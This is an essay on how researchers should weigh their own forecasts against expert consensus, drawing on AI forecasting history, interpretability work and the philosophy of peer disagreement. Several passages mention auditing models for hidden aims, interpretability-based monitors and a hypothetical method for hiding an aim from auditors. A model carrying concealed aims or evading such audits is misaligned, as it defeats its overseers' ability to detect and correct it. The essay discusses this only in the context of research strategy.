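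Several critics were right about something, though not always in their main argument. Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the forecast simply assumed chips would keep getting cheaper for decades, an assumption that has mattered little so far. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the estimate for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that estimate turned out to be the forecast's weak point. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than the forecast assumed and said that the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers. He was right about both, though he had two more years of data than Cotra.

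Yudkowsky's case is harder to judge. He argued that the amount of computation AGI needs cannot be estimated from biology, because it depends on how much people know about building AGI. He also thought somebody would probably find a new approach before the 2050s. Alexander credits him with being right about the earlier dates but not about the new approach, since existing methods mostly kept improving predictably.

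*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that a new approach did arrive, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering. It estimates that training GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. It also objects that over 90% of the evolutionary estimate came from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems it considers a wholly unrealistic guide to AI.

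The worms are a fair objection to that one comparison, but the forecast barely depended on it. Alexander reports that using only the most plausible comparison, a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same dates. A more serious problem is that the forecast depended heavily on one growth rate that nobody has studied. A reader who put different values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time got a median of about 2030 instead of 2052, so the model is weak evidence for either date.

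It is also too early to call 2052 wrong. The growth rates are measured, but Alexander judges the date against current opinion, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022, but the LEAP experts' median in spring 2026 was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

### Taking neural networks apart

One disagreement within alignment research resembles the interpretability sceptic's. Some researchers hoped to reverse-engineer networks by identifying every part and working out what it does. A major obstacle is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023 researchers began to make progress with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Ideally each item has one meaning, such as "a legal document" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".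 That October, after a success on a small model, Anthropic said that the main remaining obstacle was engineering, not science.

Others doubted the whole plan. Two months earlier, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that detecting deception this way was out of reach and that other safety work was more promising.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests, including kinds that had not appeared in training. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted directly to the model's internal activity, worked better. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

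On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was already basing some of its monitors on it, though Lindsey said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

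People who doubted full reverse-engineering have therefore been right so far, although nobody has shown it to be impossible. Those who thought interpretability would have no practical use look less right. The hidden-aims test only requires auditors to name a model's aim, and a tool that turns internal activity into text might be enough for that. The difficulty of explaining a whole model is therefore a poor reason for the sceptic to lower the estimate from 30% to 2%, and progress on translating internal activity is a reason to raise it.

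### Warnings of catastrophe

Yudkowsky and a few others warned that AI might destroy humanity when hardly any academics took the idea seriously. Many more researchers are worried now, and in one 2026 survey over half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This change of opinion does not show that the warnings were correct.

The lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that they were wrong either. Suppose a pessimist gives AI a 90% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe and an optimist gives it 10%, but for one by the end of 2026 they give only 4% and 1%. If none happens by then, the evidence favours the optimist by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.96, or about 1.03.

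Both sides can therefore feel vindicated by the same years. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong to expect AGI in about 30 years and to put the chance of ruin at 10% or less. A researcher familiar with the organisation's work agreed that those were roughly its views in 2020, but thought the 10% still "seems fine in retrospect", since little evidence about ruin had come in. The two sides could at least argue about measured growth rates when they disagreed over AGI's arrival date.

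Opinion can also reverse within months. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, studied the models behind *AI 2027* before its publication and thought its scenario would take longer. During 2025, three of the people who wrote the scenario moved towards FutureSearch's more cautious view, and in early 2026 two of them moved back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates slightly closer again. Anyone who treated agreement as proof would have judged FutureSearch right in 2025 and *AI 2027* right in 2026.

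The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more recently. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Ege Erdil had seen the same results but was still far more cautious in a debate two weeks later. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Neither forecast has been tested, so it is too early to count Patel's change of mind or Erdil's caution as a success or a failure.

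### Survivorship among dissenters

People remember dissenters who turned out to be right, which makes dissent look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each make three independent predictions, and each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true. Each person has a one in 1,000 chance of getting all three right, so on average one person will do it by luck. That person will have an impressive record and probably a large audience.

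Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 have real insight, which raises their chance of getting each prediction right to 30%. On average, 0.27 people from this group will get all three right, compared with 0.99 people from the other 990. Someone with a perfect record therefore has about a 21% chance of being one of the ten, up from 1% before the predictions, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

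Predictions are often not independent, which makes a perfect record even less impressive. A person who believed that larger networks would keep improving might have predicted the success of GPT-3, AI gold at the Olympiad and earlier dates for AGI. If all three predictions depend on that belief and a tenth of the 1,000 people hold it, then 100 people will get all three right when it proves true, but each will have been right about only one thing.

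A complete list of someone's predictions, including the embarrassing ones, is the best protection against being misled by a few successes. Gwern has marked failures in old essays, nostalgebraist added corrections to a 2021 post, and Yudkowsky discusses his 1999 forecast. These records are more useful than a short list of successes, even though they look worse.

### What separated the hits from the misses

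The successful dissenters mostly bet on something that already worked on a small scale. Simard and colleagues had good results on handwritten digits, and Gwern could point to trends that had held across many sizes of model. While a trend was still strong, Marcus and nostalgebraist predicted that it would stop mattering. Capsules are an exception, since they also worked on digits but then did poorly on photographs.

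Claims about technology were also more accurate than claims about how people would respond to it. Hinton was closer to right about software reading scans than about jobs for radiologists, and Gwern was right about models but wrong about the companies that made them. The most useful criticism of Cotra's forecast was an explanation of why one number was weak. Reputation was a poor guide, because Hinton, Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist were each right on some questions and wrong on others.

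These patterns come from about ten famous cases, nearly all from one long period in which AI improved as computing power grew. Someone reviewing the record in 1990, after AI funding had collapsed twice, might have concluded that people who predicted limits were usually right.

A sample this small also produces patterns by chance. Suppose there are five hits and five misses, and a feature appears in four of the hits but only one of the misses. If the feature were assigned to five of the ten cases at random, a split at least this favourable to the hits would occur about 10% of the time. A reviewer who checks ten independent features has about a 66% chance of finding at least one that separates the cases this well, even if none of them is related to being right.

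## How much weight to give your own view

A researcher with a tested source of advantage still has to decide how far to trust it. The researcher who gave AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 has to decide how far to move towards the panel's 10%, and the interpretability sceptic has to decide how far to move from 2% towards colleagues' 30%. Philosophers have spent about two decades on a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally able people study the same evidence and reach different answers.

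### Aumann's agreement theorem

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

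The theorem works because a stated probability reveals something about the evidence behind it. Hal Finney gave an example in which two players each see a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that both landed heads. Each sees heads and says 50%. A player who had seen tails would have said 0%, so each can infer that the other coin is also heads, and both move to 100%. If they had just averaged their opinions, they would have stayed at 50%.

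The proof needs more than a shared prior. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four things that must also be common knowledge: which prior the two people share, that both revise it by the standard rule of probability, that whenever they know something they also know that they know it, and that neither has learned anything false. If any of these assumptions fails, the two people can still disagree.

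Alignment researchers rarely meet these conditions. Someone who used to work in computer security may expect any system to fail until shown otherwise, while someone from machine learning may expect methods to keep improving. They disagree before seeing any evidence about interpretability. However, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the theorem to weaker conditions, under which two people with the same prior can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them has made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that ideal reasoners agree because each aims only at the truth, so the theorem is no argument for compromising.

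### The equal weight view

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives a different argument for meeting in the middle. Two friends watch a close horse race. Beforehand, each considers the other an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. One thinks Horse A won, and the other is equally sure that Horse B did.

If the first friend learns of the disagreement and stays 70% sure of Horse A, she must think it 70% likely that her friend made the mistake. If they disagree on 100 races and she does the same each time, she will conclude that she was right on 70 of them and is clearly the better judge, without seeing any official results. Elga calls this absurd, since nobody can learn that they are the better judge just by noticing that someone disagrees with them. The first friend should therefore drop to 50%.

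Some people's opinions can still deserve more weight than others'. In Elga's full version, people who disagree should each be as confident as they would have been, before considering the question, that they would be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. Someone who already believed that a friend made 80% of the mistakes when they disagreed in hot weather can be 80% confident when they disagree on a hot day. When two diners split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can be confident too, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong.

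The rule is useful because a researcher can measure the starting figure. Suppose a researcher and a colleague have disagreed about whether 20 experiments would succeed, and the researcher was right 14 times. The researcher can start their next disagreement of this kind a little under 70% confident, since some of that record may be luck. The extra confidence comes from the experimental results rather than the researcher's opinion of their own arguments.

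### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one made a mistake.

Splitting the difference is even harder to defend when both people are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but one person is at 70% and the other at 90%, they both end up at 80%. Kelly doubts that two people can make an unreasonable belief reasonable by averaging their opinions. In his alternative, the total evidence view, people weigh the original evidence as well as each other's opinions, and how much each matters depends on the case.

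Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take other people's views into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is correct, because people who have made a mistake in a proof usually feel just as sure as people who haven't.

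The total evidence view is hard to use as a guide because it lets whoever read the evidence correctly adjust their view less, but neither person knows which of them that is. It is most useful when someone can put their reasoning in a form others can check. The mathematician could now have a computer check the proof, and the interpretability sceptic could test whether 20 published explanations hold in the next version of a model. Until they do, Elga's rule is safer.

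### Lewis's case for strong modesty

Lewis applies epistemic modesty to almost all beliefs. His argument starts with two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed everything they know about a tree. Adam thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows only these two estimates has no reason to favour either and should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice have no better evidence than the outsider about which of them reasons better, so they should say 60% too.

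A forecast's squared error is the square of the distance between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while a forecast of 60% has an error of 0.16. If it isn't an oak, their errors average 0.40, and the error for 60% is 0.36. Either way, somebody who can't tell which judge is better will have a lower error on average by taking 60% than by picking a judge at random.

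Lewis argues that averaging the two figures already accounts for Adam's knowledge of leaves, because that knowledge is the reason for his 80%. If Adam then moves the average back up because of the leaves, he counts that knowledge twice.

Averaging helps more as the number of people grows. If their errors are independent, the typical error of an average of ten guesses is about a third that of a single guess, and for an average of 100 it is a tenth.

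Lewis also discusses the reasons dissenters give for trusting themselves. Expert bias may not be a good reason, because the dissenter may share the bias and biased experts may still know more. If the dissenter has a new argument, the right belief is a cautious guess at what the experts would think after hearing it. The dissenter can check that guess by publishing the argument. If the experts barely change their views, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

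### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky objects that modest people ignore much of what they know about themselves. He has studied common errors of judgment and practised avoiding them, and he thinks his estimate of his own reliability should reflect that. The usual reply is that any crackpot also believes in their own method. That reply is based on only one fact about him, that he thinks his method is good, and he thinks ignoring everything else leads to absurd conclusions. For example, people who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If about a third of the moments in which people believe this are dreams, and nobody may use any other evidence, everyone should think they have a one in three chance of being asleep right now.

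Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that anyone holds such a crude view, and Lewis does not hold it. Most people believe in a god, but he assigns theism a probability of about 10% because he gives more weight to better-informed groups and less to people who took the belief from one another. This weighting avoids the absurd conclusions, but he has to judge for himself which groups to trust. Yudkowsky argues that everyone must rely on their own reasoning somewhere.

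He also describes a disagreement that he lost. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to abandon failing projects, while his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise a lesson and see what happened. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he trusted his own judgment over hers. An outsider would have trusted his judgment too, because he was better known then. The script took about two months to write, and it failed. Afterwards he was much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons, but he did not become more deferential to people in general. This is close to what Elga recommends, because the result of one disagreement determined how much weight each person's view got in the next.

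Yudkowsky argues that modesty often expresses anxiety about status. He describes someone who wanted a programming job but planned to study for three months before applying, when a single interview would have shown whether the studying was necessary. Another person liked physics but was training to be a nurse because success was certain. He also thinks that many people are offended when somebody claims more status than the group has granted, and that asking "who are you to disagree with the experts?" can be a way to put that person back in their place.

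Yudkowsky rightly argues against modesty before speculating about why people like it, because a belief can be both comforting and true. Dissent has emotional attractions too, such as feeling cleverer than one's colleagues. The useful part of his speculation is a way to check whether fear is behind a researcher's modesty. If a modest researcher expects an idea to fail and could find out in an afternoon, accuracy is no reason to avoid the test. A researcher who still puts it off is probably afraid of failing.

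### Whether modesty defeats itself

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view. Under its own rule, someone who is 90% sure of the view and meets a peer who gives it 20% must drop to 55%, and further disagreement could leave them thinking it false. Lewis accepts that few philosophers share his view and proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.

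In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) thinks such an exception is hard to justify, because views about modesty come from the same fallible reasoning as other philosophical views. He argues instead that people can reasonably keep forming modest beliefs while doubting that modesty is correct. He imagines a student who lowers her confidence in a philosophical claim from 95% to 75% after seeing a survey of experts. More advanced students then persuade her that rational people trust only their own minds. She now suspects that her 75% confidence is irrational, but she still has good evidence that she often gets such questions wrong.

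Christensen argues that this evidence is enough. Someone short of oxygen who knows that people in that condition get one sum in six right should be about 17% confident in their answer, and they can see why without a theory of rationality. Similarly, a researcher whose past forecasts were worse than a survey's median can use the median without settling the philosophical debate. Given the objection, nobody should be certain of the equal weight view, but researchers should still take a record of mistakes into account.

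The blog post *Epistemic modesty* raises a related worry. If people should lower their confidence because their reasoning may be flawed, they should apply the same doubt to the corrected belief, and so on until they believe almost nothing. A measured track record stops this regress. If events that a researcher called 90% likely happened 70% of the time, the researcher should correct 90% to 70% only once, because the 70% already reflects every kind of mistake the researcher made, including mistakes about their own reliability.

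### Whether anyone can identify a peer

It is easy to tell whether two people are equally good at arithmetic. Elga admits that this is much harder in politics or ethics. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer.

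This lets Elga avoid the conclusion that people must suspend judgment on everything controversial, but it has a serious drawback, because Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident. Two camps that follow this rule will each accept only their own members as peers and grow more certain as they argue.

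Something similar can happen in alignment. A researcher who expects catastrophe may think that an optimistic colleague is wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether models will deceive their developers, and whether anyone would notice. The researcher then treats each of these judgments as a reason to discount the colleague on the next question. They can avoid this by rating people only on questions that somebody else has settled, such as how an experiment turned out. Even then, neither side's view deserves much extra weight on long-term questions like the probability of catastrophe, because short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with long-term beliefs in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

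### What happens if everyone defers

If every researcher adopted the consensus and stopped examining the evidence, there would soon be no informed consensus to adopt. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Marc-Kevin Daoust uses a jury to explain why a group needs members who keep their own ways of reasoning, even if they trust the group more than themselves. If 99 jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of them instead copy the remaining juror, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

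Lewis sensibly replies that researchers can report their impressions but act on their all-things-considered beliefs. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories to push the profession towards the truth but thinks he should carry out the consensus policy if he were made dictator. Similarly, the sceptic can publish the case for 2% and still use a higher figure when advising a laboratory.

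This may be hard to live with. Lewis suspects that people who do groundbreaking work often need to be overconfident, because few can spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong. (Whether such an idea deserves those years is a separate question, since an improbable success can still be worth pursuing.)

### Averaging two estimates

None of these philosophers gives a formula for an all-things-considered belief, but a common method is to average log odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The panel's 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and log odds of −2.20, and the researcher's 40% to odds of 2/3 and log odds of −0.41.

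With equal weights, the average log odds are −1.30, which means odds of 0.27, or a probability of about 21%. If the researcher's view gets a quarter of the weight, the average is −1.75 and the probability is about 15%. Averaging the percentages directly would give 25% and 17.5%. The gap between 2% and 4% is much larger in log odds than the gap between 50% and 52%, which makes sense because going from 2% to 4% doubles how often one expects the event.

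| Weight on one's own view | Researcher at 40%, panel at 10% | Sceptic at 2%, colleagues at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One vote among everyone | 10% | 28% |
| A quarter | 15% | 17% |
| Half | 21% | 9% |
| Three quarters | 30% | 4% |

If everyone in the group is a peer, the first row is the strong modesty that Lewis defends. The researcher would have one vote among 278 and barely change the panel's figure, while the sceptic would have one vote among 31.

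### Adding separate evidence

An average always falls between the two estimates, which is wrong if the two sides have separate evidence pointing the same way. Suppose that the researcher and the panel both started from 5%, or odds of 1/19. The panel's evidence alone raised this to 10%, which multiplied the odds by 2.1. The researcher's evidence alone raised it to 40%, which multiplied them by 12.7. Someone with both bodies of evidence should apply both likelihood ratios:

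1/19 × 2.1 × 12.7 = 1.4

Odds of 1.4 correspond to a probability of about 58%. This is higher than either estimate because each side had found reasons to go above 5% that the other side lacked.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. If both sides had started from 20%, the panel's evidence would have counted against the event, and the combined figure would be 23%. The calculation also requires the two sides' evidence to be independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew whether the event would happen would learn nothing more about the researcher's evidence from seeing the panel's.

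To find out which calculation applies, both sides can list their reasons and cross out the ones they share. If none are left, they disagree only about what the evidence means, and averaging is appropriate. If each side has reasons left, they should combine those as separate evidence. Kelly makes the same distinction about the horse race, where each friend has evidence the other lacks, namely how the finish looked to them.

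Sometimes only one side has evidence that the other lacks. Elga imagines trusting a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% but doesn't know that somebody has secretly been seeding the clouds. The person seeding them should ask what the forecaster would say if she knew, rather than average her 5% with their own guess. A researcher with an unpublished result can do the same by showing it to a few members of the panel, if their employer allows it, and asking for a new estimate.

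Most real disagreements about AI rest on shared evidence, such as the same papers, public models and benchmark scores. The researcher at 40% and many of the panelists had read papers and tried models, and everyone knew about that summer's Olympiad medals. Adding the two estimates would count those medals twice, so 58% would be far too high, and the researcher should average instead.

### A base-rate check

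A dissenter can also ask how often ideas like theirs prove right. Suppose 5% do. The dissenter then runs some checks, such as searching for earlier attempts and trying the idea on a small scale. Suppose right ideas pass these checks 60% of the time and wrong ones 10%.

| Out of 1,000 dissenting ideas | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 50 | 950 |
| Ideas that pass the checks | 30 | 95 |

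Of the 125 ideas that pass, 30 (24%) are right. An idea that passes is almost five times as likely to be right as it was before the checks, but it is still probably wrong. An idea that fails has about a 2% chance of being right.

Rejecting more wrong ideas helps more than passing more right ones. If 90% of right ideas passed the check instead of 60%, the 24% would rise to 32%. If 5% of wrong ideas passed instead of 10%, the 24% would rise to 39%. Dissenters who grade their own checks probably let too many wrong ideas through. If 30% of wrong ideas passed, the figure would be only 10%.

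Nobody knows how often alignment researchers who disagree with the consensus are right. Lewis thinks that even people known for being right against the majority are wrong more often than right, but he gives no count, and famous cases are a biased sample. A researcher should therefore try several values for this base rate. With the same checks, a base rate of 1% gives a 6% chance that the researcher is right, and a base rate of 20% gives a 60% chance.

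The 5% in the example is low because most dissenting ideas are wrong, so it already accounts for the field's disagreement. A researcher who gets 24% and then lowers it because most colleagues think the idea is wrong has counted that disagreement twice.

### Double counting among experts

Experts who defer to one another cause the same problem on a larger scale. Kelly quotes the philosopher G.A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction about language, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, presumably because each group found its own teachers persuasive. Kelly concludes that if a student believes something because a teacher does, the student's belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's, even if the teacher is an excellent judge.

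Statisticians have a formula for how much such opinions are worth. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose the errors of the sceptic's 30 colleagues have a correlation of 0.3, because the colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other. They then count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about three, independent people. Adding more colleagues like them would not raise this above 3.3. If the sceptic is as accurate as any one of them and makes independent errors, the sceptic's view deserves about a quarter of the weight, and the combined estimate is 17%.

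Dissenters should be suspicious of this result because they will like it. The sceptic has read the same papers as the colleagues, and disagreeing with them doesn't make the sceptic's errors independent of theirs. If the sceptic's errors are as strongly correlated with the colleagues' errors as those are with one another, each person should again get the same weight, and the estimate returns to 28%.

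Published surveys can make double counting worse. If panelists see that the median is 10% and move towards it, the next survey will show closer agreement even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. As with the informational cascades in which researchers copied earlier choices, the remedy is to collect each person's impression before they see anyone else's. The sceptic can also ask each colleague what they thought before they heard other opinions.

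### Raising and lowering the weight

A researcher's best reason to give their own view more weight is a record of being right in similar disagreements, as judged by someone else. Other reasons are that experts move towards the researcher's view when they hear the argument, or that few experts have studied the question. Researchers should give their own view less weight if their reputation depends on the answer, if their confidence comes mainly from how convincing the argument feels, or if experts already know the argument and reject it.

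The researcher at 40% can reasonably give their own estimate a quarter of the weight, which gives 15%. The original 40% did better on the question of ability alone, but one result can't show which weight works best over many questions. If the researcher first raises the panel's 10% to 20%, to correct for forecasters' usual caution about AI, the average becomes 24%. This correction is legitimate only if the researcher hadn't already used it to reach 40%.

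The sceptic can claim a little more weight for their own view. In the test with 20 experiments, the sceptic predicted results better than a colleague with the usual view, and fairly few interpretability researchers had compared two versions of a model. But the sceptic shares most of the colleagues' evidence, and skill at predicting short experiments may not carry over to the hidden-aims test. Giving the sceptic's view a weight between a quarter and a third produces an estimate of 13% to 17%, which is below the colleagues' median but well within the range of their answers. The sceptic can still report an impression of 2%, but should base decisions on a figure nearer 15%.

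## Choosing research and keeping score when you disagree

An idea that passes the checks in the base-rate example has a 24% chance of being right. A researcher who accepts that figure thinks the idea is probably wrong, but may still have good reason to spend a year on it.

### What an unlikely idea is worth

Suppose a project is worth ten times its cost if it works and nothing if it fails. At a 24% chance of success, its expected value is 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 times its cost. About 76 out of 100 such projects would fail, but the other 24 would more than cover the cost of all 100. The expected value would be less than the cost only if the chance of success were below 10%.

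The project also has to beat the alternatives. An alternative with an 80% chance of being worth three times its cost has the same expected value, and most people would find its risk easier to accept. The tenfold payoff is also usually a guess, and people who like an idea tend to guess high.

The expected value of 2.4 times the cost assumes that nobody else would have succeeded. If other teams are working on the same problem and would succeed in 80% of the cases in which the researcher would, the researcher adds only a 4.8% chance of success (0.24 × 0.2). The expected value then falls to 0.48 times the cost, unless getting the result sooner is worth a lot. An unpopular idea can therefore be a better choice than a popular one with the same odds of success.

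The expected value of 2.4 also leaves out anything learned from failure. If a clear failure would save other people from trying the same thing, it might be worth half the project's cost, which adds 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. In a closer case, this can lift the expected value above the project's cost. A project worth only four times its cost if it works has an expected value of 0.96 without the value of an informative failure and 1.34 with it. We learn little from a failure if nobody can tell whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was poor, as with Hinton's capsules, which ran badly on existing chips.

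The answer can reverse if a mistaken project harms other people. If that harm is five times the project's cost, the expected harm is 0.76 × 5 = 3.8, which is more than the expected benefit of 2.4. Even harm of about 1.8 times the cost would cancel the project's net benefit.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the interpretability sceptic finds a way to train a hidden aim into a model without auditors' tools detecting it. Publishing the method might help people improve the tools, or it might help somebody hide an aim in a model they release. Three other groups have found the same method and are also deciding whether to publish. If each group relies on its own judgment, the method becomes public as soon as the most optimistic group decides to publish.

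Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, but each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random but unbiased error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action would do good. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% (1 − 0.84⁴), and with 20 it is about 97%.

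One remedy is for everyone to demand a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. Another is to hold a vote, or to imagine how most of the people able to act would vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

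A serious objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, points to that paper's admission that more conformity might not have improved history. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone actions mainly when they turned out well. They also cite one that turned out badly, the landowner Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859.

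The curse matters most when an action is hard to undo. Rechecking 20 published explanations of neural networks would harm nobody if the sceptic's theory were wrong, so the sceptic doesn't need anyone's agreement to do it. Publishing a way to defeat auditors is hard to undo, so the sceptic should talk to the other three groups first.

### Why a field should back several approaches

Researchers who agree about the evidence may still do best by working on different things. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that one of two methods is more promising, so they all use it. Only the other method could have succeeded, so Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem."

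In one of Kitcher's models, the chance that n people succeed with a method is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose a field has 20 researchers and k is 0.2. The popular approach has a p of 60%, the unpopular one has a p of 24%, and at most one of them can work. If all 20 choose the popular approach, the field has a 59% chance of success. If 12 choose it and eight choose the other, the chance is 74%. A 13th person on the popular approach would add 1.0 percentage point, while the eighth person on the unpopular one adds 1.1.

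All 20 can agree that the unpopular approach will probably fail. Kitcher thinks someone who cared only about their own chance of finding the truth should work on the better-supported theory, and that the reason to work on a less-supported one comes from belonging to a group. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, and Kitcher considers this a good use of their time even if du Toit was wrong to believe the theory.

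Ambition can produce some of this division. Suppose the 20 researchers care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. People will leave the crowded approach until nobody gains by moving. That leaves 17 on the popular approach and three on the other, with a 69% chance of success. If a few people were enough to get most of what each approach can offer, the prize-seekers would divide roughly in proportion to the approaches' prospects, about 14 to six.

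This fails when an approach needs several people to make any progress. No one gains by switching alone, so the whole field can stay on its current approach. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director can solve this by switching a whole team at once. A dissenter whose idea needs five people should try to recruit four others before spending a year on it.

Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and anyone who was about to make it gets none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule helps to spread researchers efficiently across programmes when a second success would add little to the first. His later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines ways the rule could fail.

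The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) reviews several weaknesses that other modellers have found. The division of effort gets worse when researchers know little about what others are doing or how likely each project is to succeed. Well-connected scientists can get credit for discoveries that others made at the same time. The race to be first can also favour small, unreliable studies. Strevens's condition often fails in alignment research, because a second team's confirmation that a safety method works could be very valuable.

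### How closely researchers should follow one another

A field can also lose a good approach because discouraging news spreads too quickly. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it learns more slowly.

In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they're in touch with. If everyone sees an unlucky run for the new drug, they may all stop using it, and then no new results arrive to correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some will probably miss the bad news and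 keep testing.

Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had relied on a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

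Zollman's finding depends heavily on the numbers in the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran the model with many other values and found that less communication helps only when the question is hard (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage of less communication is under two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%. The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.1% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group was right every time but needed 1,977 rounds.

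Rosenstock and colleagues therefore prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing an option that looks worse, or requiring more data before anyone drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later models in which well-connected groups do better than sparsely connected ones if their members hesitate before abandoning a theory. But in another model, researchers who are free to choose leave too much exploration to others.

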